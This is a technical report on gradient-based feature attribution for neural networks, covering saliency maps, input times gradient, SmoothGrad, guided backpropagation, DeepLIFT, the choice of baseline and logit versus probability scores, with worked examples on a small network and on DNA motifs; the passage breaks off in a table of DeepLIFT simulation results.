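# Gradient-based attribution for neural networks and the choice of baseline

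## What feature attribution asks and how a backward pass answers it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel of a photograph, a word of a review, an applicant's income) a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. For a photograph, people usually view these numbers as a heatmap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions that a doctor can use attributions to see which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation, and a developer can use them to look for faults in the model.

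The methods in this report all start from the gradient, the rate at which a network's output changes for a very small change in each input feature. The best known are saliency maps, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They take little compute, because one or a few backward passes through the network produce scores for all the features. Most of them also need a baseline, a reference input for comparison, such as an all-black image. The user chooses the baseline, and a different choice can change the scores a great deal.

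Attribution treats a neural network as a function f that takes d numbers and returns one score. A classifier returns a score for every class, so the analyst first picks one, usually that of the predicted class. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any rule that takes a function and an input and returns d numbers, one per feature. This definition is so broad that it includes a rule that returns random numbers. What the numbers mean depends on which of two easily confused questions the method is meant to answer.

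### The gradient of a small network

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one score. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The score is 2 times the first unit, minus the second, plus 4 times the third. For the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the two passes through the hidden layer look like this:

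| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Weight in the score | Rate passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1·2 + 4·1 = 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1·2 − 3·1 = −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The forward pass is the ordinary run from input to output. It produces the values in the second and third columns and ends with the score, 2·5 − 2 + 4·0 = 8.

The backward pass starts at the score and works towards the inputs by the chain rule of calculus: rates multiply along a route through the network and add up over routes. If a hidden unit's value rises a little, the score changes at the rate of that unit's weight, so the first rates are 2, −1 and 4. Next comes the ReLU. A unit with a positive sum lets its rate through unchanged. The third unit had a negative sum, a tiny change in the inputs leaves it at zero, and so its rate becomes 0. Finally each input collects the three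 rates, each multiplied by the weight that joins the input to that unit:

- x1: 2·3 + (−1)·(−1) + 0·1 = 7
- x2: 2·(−1) + (−1)·4 + 0·(−3) = −6

The gradient is (7, −6). As a check, raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 raises the score from 8 to 8.07. But the rate holds only near this input. Once x1 passes 3, the third unit switches on and the rate for x1 rises from 7 to 11.

This procedure is backpropagation, which engineers use to train networks. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that the same backward pass can compute the rates of change for both the weights, which training needs, and the inputs, which attribution needs. Attribution leaves the weights unchanged.

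### Counting passes

The example used the rates 2, −1 and 0 for both inputs. A third input would have required three more multiplications but no new pass. This sharing keeps the gradient fast to compute when a network has many inputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Measuring how the score responds to changing each value separately takes 150,528 forward passes, plus one for the unchanged image. Changing all three colours of a pixel together reduces this to 50,176 plus one. The gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. Baydin and colleagues say that computing a gradient takes less computation than six evaluations of the function, and typically as much as two to three; a recent textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), gives four to five. Even at six, the gradient of this image takes about 25,000 times less computation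 than the one-at-a-time method. Running many altered images in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. Baydin and colleagues timed the backward method on a formula from physics. Estimating the gradient by nudging the variables took about 7 times as long as one evaluation of the formula with 8 variables, and about 29 times as long with 50. The backward method stayed at about twice as long. It uses more memory, though, because the backward pass depends on which units were on, so the computer must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass or compute them again.

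The slow method's 150,528 extra passes are wasted if each change is tiny, because they only approximate the gradient. But if each change is large, such as setting a feature to zero, they measure something else, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the slow method. In the small network, setting x1 to zero lowers the score from 8 to −4, and no simple calculation from the rate 7 gives that drop of 12.

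### Response and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two questions with an example about money. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradient is (1.05, 10). An extra dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so we can tell where the next dollar would earn more without knowing what the investor already holds.

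Now suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 came from the first investment and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the second figure as $1,000, but its total requires $10,000.) The ranking is now reversed, because the first investment contributed more than ten times as much as the second, even though an extra dollar in it would add far less to the final capital.

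Both answers are correct. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change, while the dollar amounts describe how much each feature contributed compared with its absence. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global. These terms are confusing because much of the literature calls any explanation of a single prediction "local". They argue that people who want an explanation usually want to know the contributions. That seems right for a refused loan or a diagnosis, but someone looking for the smallest change that would fool a classifier needs to know how the output responds to small changes.

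### Absence and the baseline

The first investment contributes $105,000 when compared with investing nothing. If the investor would have put $90,000 into it anyway, its contribution falls to 1.05 × 10,000 = $10,500, hardly more than the second investment's $10,000, even though the model and the investments are the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also give a short proof that a baseline is needed. Suppose the contributions had to add up to the output itself, and take a model that returns 5 for every input. No feature affects the output, so every contribution should be 0, but then the contributions can't add up to 5. A baseline removes the contradiction because the contributions then have to add up to the difference between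 the outputs at the input and at the baseline, which is 5 − 5 = 0.

The baseline is supposed to represent missingness, the absence of a feature. Most networks cannot take an input with a feature missing, so the baseline has to put an actual value in its place. Zero works well for money. But Ancona and colleagues note that such a value is ambiguous, because a real input may happen to have it too. A $0 on a form could mean that the client invested nothing or that a clerk left the field blank. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes DeepLIFT's baseline as a "typical uninformative background value", which states the aim fairly but doesn't explain how to find such a value.

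"Missingness" is also the name of a formal rule that a feature gets a contribution of zero when its value equals its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list this requirement in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If an investor has nothing in the second investment and the baseline is also nothing, that investment's contribution is 10 × (0 − 0) = $0.

Completeness is the property that the contributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In the investment example, 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 − 0. The DeepLIFT paper calls this property summation-to-delta. Contributions that have it account for the whole difference in output, with nothing left over or counted twice. The gradient alone does not have this property, since its entries add up to 1.05 + 10 = 11.05, which is not an amount of money.

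In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its rate multiplied by its distance from the baseline. Contributions are less obvious when features interact. In the earlier small network, the score at a baseline of (0, 0) is 0, so the contributions must add up to 8. Removing x1 alone lowers the score by 12, a contribution of 12. Removing x2 alone raises it from 8 to 20, a contribution of −12. These add up to 0 rather than 8 because each feature was removed while the other was still present, and the effect of one depends on the other.

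The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, deals with this by averaging a feature's effect on the output over all orders in which one could switch the features from baseline to actual value. Switching x1 first raises the score from 0 to 20, and switching it second raises the score from −4 to 8, so its Shapley value is (20 + 12)/2 = 16. The same calculation for x2 gives (−4 − 12)/2 = −8. The two values add up to 8, the total change in the score, as completeness requires.

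Multiplying each input by its rate gives a third set of contributions for the same prediction, 2·7 = 14 and 1·(−6) = −6. These also add up to 8, but only because this network has no constant terms. Completeness therefore rules out one of the three sets but doesn't decide between the other two, which is why researchers have proposed further axioms.

The Shapley value also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, because the product is 0 if either feature is 0. With the baseline (1, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs from the baseline. They conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions.

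The Shapley value is also hard to compute. With d features there are 2^d combinations of present and absent features, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, where there are over a million combinations. For the 224 by 224 image, adding the features one at a time in even a single order takes 150,528 forward passes. Many of the inputs would be part photograph and part baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixtures, which are unlike anything in the training data, distort the result.

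Gradient methods are meant to estimate each feature's contribution to the output with roughly as much computation as a gradient takes. They base these estimates on the rate at which the output changes with each feature, which can be misleading. When the output has flattened under saturation, the rate is near zero even for a feature that matters. In a model built from decision trees, the rate is zero almost everywhere.

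### Logits or probabilities

One choice remains before any of this can start. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities y that add up to 1:

y_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

Either the logit or the probability could serve as the score f. Most gradient methods use the logit, because the gradient of the probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. The derivative of a class's probability y with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y) (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. With only two classes, the gradient shrinks by the same factor for every feature, so the ranking of features within one image doesn't change, but scores from a confident prediction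 can't be fairly compared with scores from an uncertain one. This problem is common in language models, which often give the next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability close to 1, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits for this reason.

Methods that use a baseline have a related problem. The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), gives an example in which the sum of two inputs passes through a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax. When x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the probability is almost 1, and the contributions are 0.5 and 0. If x2 is also 50, the probability barely rises, so the two inputs split the same 0.5 and get 0.25 each. The contribution of x1 halves, even though x1 adds as much to the logit as before.

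There is also a good argument for attributing probabilities rather than logits. Softmax responds only to differences between logits, so the pairs (5, 2) and (105, 102) give identical probabilities. A feature that raises all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the classification, yet it can have a large logit gradient. Lerma and Lucas add that two trained networks could agree on every probability near an input and still produce very different logit heatmaps. They recommend probabilities in general, and logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already addressed the problem for DeepLIFT by keeping the logits but subtracting a feature's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. Contributions of 4, 4 and 4 to three classes become 0, 0 and 0, while 6, 3 and 3 become 2, −1 and −1.

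The experimental evidence leans towards using logits over probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests networks with planted triggers, so the pixels that an attribution should highlight are known. Both plain gradient methods and those that integrate gradients located the triggers better with logits, which contradicts Lerma and Lucas's advice for methods that integrate gradients. The paper also criticises attribution methods for often failing to make clear which of the two outputs they explain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still calls the choice debated. It proves that for Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, the probability version is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. To explain why a network preferred one class to another,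 an analyst can use the difference between their logits as the score. Anything that raises both logits equally then cancels, and no softmax flattens the gradient.

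## Saliency maps and input times gradient on an image classifier

A saliency map is an image of the gradient. The brightness of each pixel shows how strongly a class score responds to a small change in the same pixel of the photograph. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already used gradients to explain single predictions, with the class probability as the score. In one example, a classifier uses four measurements of an iris flower to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species. It compares each flower with its nearest neighbours in the data, which gives no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier and took its gradient instead. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. Averaging the gradients over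 all the flowers could have hidden this, because the two directions cancel.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the same idea to photographs. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first choice was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. That is a poor result today, but people still compute the maps in the same way.

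Their reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

To make the map, they

1. run the image forward and choose the logit of the highest-scoring class,
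2. run one backward pass, which gives a derivative for the red, green and blue value of every pixel,
3. drop the signs and keep the largest of the three numbers at each pixel.

The map's value at row i and column j is M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over the three colours. A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets the value 0.05. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

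### Reading the map

A bright pixel in a saliency map is one where a small change would alter the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at". This overstates what the calculation shows, because a pixel with a large derivative may still contribute little to the score.

Dropping the signs loses information too. A pixel with a green derivative of −0.05 and another with a red derivative of 0.05 look equally bright, though more green lowers the score and more red raises it. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides evidence against a class. But in *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for dropping the signs. A dark ball on a bright background tends to have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones,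 although both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, whereas signs were useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also recommend capping the brightest 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Saliency maps carry some information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues took the brightest 5% of a map's pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and a segmentation program then used colour to complete the outline. With a network trained only on class labels, this method had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winner, which was trained on marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. Part of the method's accuracy came from the segmentation program, which they added because a map may pick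 out only the most distinctive part of an object.

### Input times gradient and its hidden baseline

Input times gradient multiplies each feature's value by its derivative and keeps the sign:

contribution of feature i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* presents input times gradient as a substantial improvement on saliency maps and explains the product x_i · ∂f/∂x_i as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature x_i were set to zero. If the function f were linear in x_i, setting x_i to zero would change the output by −x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

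In the small network from the previous section, the estimates were 14 and −6, while removing each feature in turn gave 12 and −12. The estimates are wrong because hidden units switch on or off as a feature is removed, and the gradient at (2, 1) doesn't capture those changes.

Input times gradient thus has a baseline of zero, even though the user never chooses one. The color that zero represents depends on how the programmer prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so zero in their network represents an average pixel. In other networks, zero represents black. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the method then never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies it correctly, because the gradient at each of the ball's pixels is multiplied by zero. Adding a constant to all the pixels and adjusting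 the first layer to compensate changes the products but not the gradient.

The product of input and gradient tends to look sharper than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness comes from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient is the same on both sides. A sharp map is therefore weak evidence for the method. A better justification is that in a linear model, each product is exactly that input's contribution to the output relative to a baseline of zero.

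Layer-wise relevance propagation, another well-known method, passes the score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each unit's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* and Ancona and colleagues show that in ReLU networks its basic rule gives the same numbers as input times gradient, apart from a small term that prevents division by zero.

### Saturation and thresholds

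Two functions of one variable show how badly the estimate can fail. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. The function g(x) = ReLU(x − 10) stays at 0 until x reaches 10, then rises.

| Function | x | Output | Gradient | Input times gradient | Change from the output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
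| g | 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |

At x = 2, f has saturated. The whole output of 1 is due to x, but the gradient is 0, so multiplying it by the input still gives an attribution of 0.

Setting an input to zero reveals its contribution when the function has one variable, but this can fail when there are two. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* shows this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1). Either input alone brings the output to 1, so setting one of them to zero changes nothing, and both the gradient and the one-at-a-time test give (0, 0). Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Photographs often contain redundant evidence of this kind, such as two ears when one would be enough to recognise the animal.

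The second function has the opposite fault. As x moves from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises by only 0.01, but input times gradient jumps from 0 to 10.01. The constant inside the ReLU contributes −10, which brings the total back to 0.01. But a heatmap shows only the features, so the viewer sees a large contribution to an output that has hardly changed, and two almost identical images can get very different heatmaps.

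### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Some researchers looked for clearer pictures by changing the backward pass itself. Deconvolution, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), runs a network in reverse to find the part of an image that excites a given unit. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the ordinary backward pass except at a ReLU. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), combines the two rules:

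- The gradient blocks a signal where the unit's sum was negative in the forward pass.
- Deconvolution blocks a signal that is itself negative and ignores the forward pass.
- Guided backpropagation blocks a signal if either of these holds.

For the small network at (2, 1), the three rules treat the signals that arrive at the hidden units as follows:

| Hidden unit | Sum in the forward pass | Signal arriving | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
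|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Passing these signals back to the inputs gives (7, −6) for the gradient, (10, −14) for deconvolution and (6, −2) for guided backpropagation. Only the gradient gives the actual rates of change. Guided backpropagation understates the negative effect of x2 because much of that effect goes through unit 2, which lowers the score.

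Discarding negative signals can also erase positive evidence. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), increasing x toward 1 raises the output by shrinking the ReLU term, which is subtracted. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 1, but the signal propagated back to the ReLU is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block it and give x a score of 0. They do the same at every other value of x.

Guided backpropagation nevertheless makes sharp pictures with clean outlines of the object. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes this to a partial reconstruction of the input image, unrelated to the network's decision. Two observations fit this explanation. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two classes present in the same photograph and found that guided backpropagation separated them least well. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in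 Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that randomising a network's weights often leaves such pictures nearly unchanged. The 2025 paper still holds that the pictures show which input information a network used. On either account, they do not show how much each pixel contributed to the output. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds that this insensitivity to the network can arise only in methods that modify backpropagation, so plain gradients do not have it.

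### Noise and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives change sharply when the image changes very slightly. To check, they added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph in small steps, so little that the first and last images looked the same. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel rose and fell by a large fraction of the map's largest value.

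ReLU networks make such swings likely. The network is linear, with a constant gradient, until a unit switches on or off, which makes the gradient jump. The small network has one such jump where x1 passes 3. A large network has many units, so a tiny step can cross many of these switching points.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

smoothed map at x = (1/n) · [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noise_n)]

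Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, which require 50 backward passes instead of one. They judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 images, because nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input removes the jump in the gradient of g(x) = ReLU(x − 10), but helps less with the saturation of f. For g and noise with a standard deviation of 1, about half the copies land on each side of 10, so the average gradient is 0.496 at x = 9.99 and 0.504 at x = 10.01. Multiplying by x at 10.01 would still give about 5, far more than the output of 0.01. For f at x = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one copy in a million falls below 1, where the function rises, so the average gradient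 stays at practically zero.

According to Sarpong and Commey, if the maps keep their signs, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over the noise. If the maps use absolute values, the average is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, a derivative that is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half averages to 0 with signs and to 1 without them. The noise also creates impossible images, with pixels darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these as a separate source of noise in the map and puts their share as high as 12.6%.

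### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

A more basic problem than graininess is that logit gradients may not faithfully reflect how the network classifies, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so one can add the same function of the image to every logit, whatever the function is, without changing the probabilities. The gradient of that function then appears in every logit's map.

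Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. The gradient of A's logit is (3, 0) and that of B's is (1, 2), so a saliency map for A highlights only x1. Adding 50·x2 to both logits changes the gradients to (3, 50) and (1, 52). x2 now dominates the map for A, although the class probabilities are unchanged for every input.

The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this weakness, because it subtracts the average logit gradient, weighted by the probabilities p:

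∇ log p_A = ∇z_A − (p_A ∇z_A + p_B ∇z_B)

It is (0.4, −0.4) both before and after the change. The gradient of the difference between the two logits also stays the same, at (2, −2). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the trick to a real image network, where it radically alters a logit heatmap meant to locate a soccer ball.

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that those of ordinary networks resemble objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient of a logit would then point towards images that are more typical of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an ordinary network and three variants. They trained one variant to bring the implicit image model closer to real images, another to move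 it further away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. Then they replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean colour and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the variant with the closer image model and the one with the gradient penalty, and most for the variant with the worse image model.

Those two networks might just tolerate damaged images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also tested all four networks' maps on the ordinary network, using each map to choose which pixels to replace. The maps from the closer and penalised variants worked better than the ordinary network's own. This suggests that a good map may depend heavily on what objects look like in general, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain one particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation, but say that anyone who does should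 use them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. The closer variant was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 72.2% against 78.0%.

The added function is artificial, and the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces one as extreme as 50·x2. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalize such a function. Log-probabilities aren't completely safe either. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a small, high-frequency term to the loss, such as 0.001·sin(10,000x), changes its value by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 10.

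### The case for plain gradients

The main recent defence comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that the grain in a map reflects the network's own sharp transitions, which sometimes make a prediction depend on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded the corner of the ReLU. Sharper corners produced grainier plain gradient maps on average, across three image collections and ten training runs for each. On this view, SmoothGrad explains a smoother substitute for the network, and they call the resulting discrepancy the explanation gap. They propose training a smoother network and using its gradients unmodified.

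The experiment gives good evidence that much of the grain comes from the network, but it doesn't show that the grain is useful. A derivative can exactly describe the effect of an invisibly small change to the image and still poorly predict the effect of any change large enough to see. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measure faithfulness by comparing how much fine detail two maps contain, which doesn't test whether the bright pixels matter to the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of a model or a limitation of the method.

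Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, yields plain gradient maps with recognisable shapes and fewer bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to an implicit penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. If every pixel may move by at most ε, a linear function can change by at most ε times that sum. A network that resists such changes must therefore keep the sum small, and this type of penalty tends to push many derivatives to zero. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, add that such networks respond less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to realistic ones, so the gradient looks like part of a real image. Adversarial training may also make the maps more accurate. In tests on four image collections, *Do Input Gradients Highlight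 Discriminative Features?* found that large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes in robust networks but often fail to in ordinary ones. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

Gradient methods also perform unevenly across architectures, including newer ones. *HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 earlier methods on ten networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. Gradient methods ran on all ten, unlike several other methods, but their accuracy varied by as much as 0.3 between architectures in a test, scored from 0 to 1, of whether a map's peak falls on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) finds that gradient methods and class activation maps are the most likely to become unstable when the architecture changes. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps that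 SmoothGrad averages, had an instability score of 0.86 on one transformer and 73.5 on another, although a few images accounted for most of the higher score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient maps for quick inspection and debugging, but recommends tests that alter the image for finding out what a model relies on.

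## DeepLIFT on regulatory DNA and its reference sequence

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Stretches of roughly 200 to 1,000 letters regulate how active nearby genes are, because certain proteins bind to short sequences within them. A protein can usually bind to several similar sequences. For example, GATA1 binds to GATAA and GATTA. Biologists call the pattern shared by these sequences a motif. Experiments can measure where in the genome a protein binds, but often only to within a few hundred letters, which is too coarse to identify the exact sequences it binds to.

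A network can learn to predict binding from the letters alone, and attribution can then show which letters a prediction depended on. The network receives each letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and G is (0, 0, 1, 0). A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 inputs, and a letter's attribution is the sum of the scores of its four inputs.

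Mutating each letter of this sequence in turn would take 600 forward passes, three per letter. Like the gradient, this method can miss redundant evidence, such as a motif that occurs twice. Input times gradient also jumps at thresholds, as it did for ReLU(x − 10), which resembles a unit that switches on only for a good match to a motif. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed DeepLIFT to avoid both the missed evidence and the jumps, and describe it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

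### Multipliers in place of derivatives

DeepLIFT compares two forward passes:

1. Run the baseline through the network and record the value of every unit, its reference activation.
2. Run the actual input and subtract, which gives every unit a difference from reference, Δ.
3. Work backwards from the output and compute a multiplier for every unit.
4. Multiply each input's multiplier by its own Δ to get its contribution.

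The multiplier of x for a later unit t is the contribution of x to t divided by Δx:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

It resembles a derivative, but covers the whole distance from the baseline to the input instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. If x affects z through the units y₁, y₂ and so on, then

m(x→z) = m(x→y₁)·m(y₁→z) + m(x→y₂)·m(y₂→z) + …

One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers of all the inputs. If the contributions to each unit add up to that unit's Δ, the contributions of the inputs add up to the output's Δ, so completeness also holds for the whole network.

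We still need the multipliers for single operations. For a weighted sum, y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the Linear rule sets each input's multiplier to its weight. As Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, the constant b gets none of the credit, because it is the same in both passes and cancels.

The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid:

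m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

If Δx is close to zero, the software uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0, the output at x = 10.01 differs from the reference output by 0.01. The multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, and the contribution of x is 0.01, which equals the change in the output. At x = 9.99 the contribution is 0, so it no longer jumps as x crosses 10.

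Rescale also fixes the saturation problem. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The chain rule adds a factor of −1 for each of the two minus signs in f, which gives (−1)·0.5·(−1) = 0.5. The contribution of x is then 0.5·2 = 1, where the gradient gave 0.

### Evidence that cancels inside a unit

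Rescale can still lose information when a unit receives both positive and negative evidence. If a ReLU receives +2 from one input and −3 from another, and its reference is 0, its output stays at 0. Rescale then assigns both inputs a contribution of zero, although the first alone would have activated the unit.

The RevealCancel rule separates the two kinds of evidence. It adds up the positive terms as Δx⁺ and the negative terms as Δx⁻, and measures the effect of each group both before and after adding the other:

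Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Here x⁰ is the reference value. The positive terms get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative terms get Δy⁻/Δx⁻, where Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of the two groups.

The small network from the first section shows the difference. Its input is (2, 1), and the baseline here is (0, 0), where all the hidden units are 0.

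| Hidden unit | Positive term | Negative term | Credit under Rescale | Credit under RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 from x1 | −1 from x2 | 6 and −1 | 5.5 and −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 from x2 | −2 from x1 | 4 and −2 | 3 and −1 |
| 3 | 2 from x1 | −3 from x2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

Multiplying by the units' weights in the score (2, −1 and 4) gives contributions of 14 and −6 under Rescale, the same as input times gradient. RevealCancel gives 16 and −8, which exactly match the Shapley values because each hidden unit has only one positive and one negative term and the last layer is linear. In larger networks, both rules only approximate the Shapley values. The multipliers also depend on how a network is built from separate operations, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Products of inputs are especially hard to handle.

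A drawback of RevealCancel is that it may give some credit to noise when a unit stays off because its inputs are only noise. Rescale gives the noise no credit in this case.

### Two planted motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues used artificial sequences because nobody knows for certain which letters a network should use in real DNA. They generated sequences of 200 random letters, with a probability of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G, and planted motifs in them. A quarter of the sequences contained the motif of the protein GATA1, a quarter that of another protein, TAL1, a quarter both, and a quarter neither, with up to three copies of each motif. A small convolutional network learned to predict whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, whether it contained the TAL1 motif, and whether it contained both.

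For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution inside each match. TAL1 matches should get credit on the TAL1 task and the both-motifs task but not on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should get more. On the both-motifs task, a match should also get more credit when the other motif is present.

| Method | Faults in the simulation |
|---|---|
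| Guided backpropagation times input | Credited TAL1 matches for the GATA1 question; didn't show that the motifs work together; scores jumped at a threshold |
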